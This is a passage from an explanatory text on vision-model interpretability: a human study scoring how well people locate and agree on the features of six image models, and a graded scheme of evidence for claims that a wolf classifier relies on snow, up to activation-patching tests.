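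The table shows the results for the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. A pointing score of 50 is chance level, and 100 corresponds to the strongest point of the heatmap. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images, while the other four models were trained on broader data without a fixed list of classes.

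| Model | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. A person's confidence in naming a feature is therefore poor evidence that the name is right.

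The exact ranking depends on the heatmaps used as the correct answers for pointing. When Colin and colleagues graded the same clicks with maps from another method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8 and DINOv2 scored 64.9, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

Features that were active in small, compact areas were easier to understand. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this concentration and the pointing score was 0.91. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's ability, but six models can hardly establish this. The correlation between the pointing score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which was not statistically significant but was in the same direction as Zimmermann and colleagues' finding.

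### From a region to a concept

A map or a synthetic picture can suggest claims of very different strength. The table lists these claims for the wolf classifier, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The ground affects the "wolf" score of this photograph | Replace the ground with several fillings, and compare the effect with that of other regions of the same size |
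| The whiteness of the ground affects it | Change the brightness in small steps while the texture and the dog stay the same |
| The classifier generally relies on white ground | Repeat the change on many photographs, including wolves on grass and huskies on snow |
| A certain internal direction detects white ground | Predict its activation for new images, including white walls and dark ground |
| The classifier reasons by the concept "snow" | Change the direction inside the network, and test whether the effect of real snow passes through it |

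A map often comes close to supporting the first claim, and a few runs of the classifier can show whether it is true. If hiding the ground has no effect, snow on the trees may be compensating, so another run should hide both.

People most often go beyond the evidence when they make the second claim, because a map does not show which property of the snow mattered. The horse classifier was unusually easy to test because the tag was a small object that the researchers could cut out whole. The snow's whiteness has no outline to cut along, so testing whether it mattered takes an edit like those of Penzel and Denzler.

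For the third claim, both the number and the selection of photographs matter. If every husky in the test set stands on grass, even a thousand photographs will not show how the classifier treats huskies on snow. One should also report how often the prediction changes, because a shortcut may affect only some of the images, as the source tag did.

The fourth claim is about the inside of the network and doesn't follow from the first three. The classifier may rely on white ground even if no single direction represents it, and a direction that detects white ground may have no effect on the decision. Colin and colleagues' pointing task is a good model for testing such a claim because people have to predict something about an image they haven't seen.

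Showing that snow affects the "wolf" score through a particular direction in the classifier's activations requires a test that links the image, the direction and the score. Suppose that replacing the snow with grass lowers the score from 3 to 0.5. One then repeats the replacement but holds the activation along that direction at its value for the snowy photograph. If the score now falls only to 2.6, then 2.1 points of the original 2.5-point drop depend on the change along that direction. If the score still falls to 0.5, the snow affects it by another route, even if the direction clearly detects snow.

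Even a strong result does not establish that "snow" is the right name for the concept. Photographs of huskies on white sand would help to test this. If sand activates the direction and raises the "wolf" score as much as snow does, the classifier is using something closer to "bright ground".
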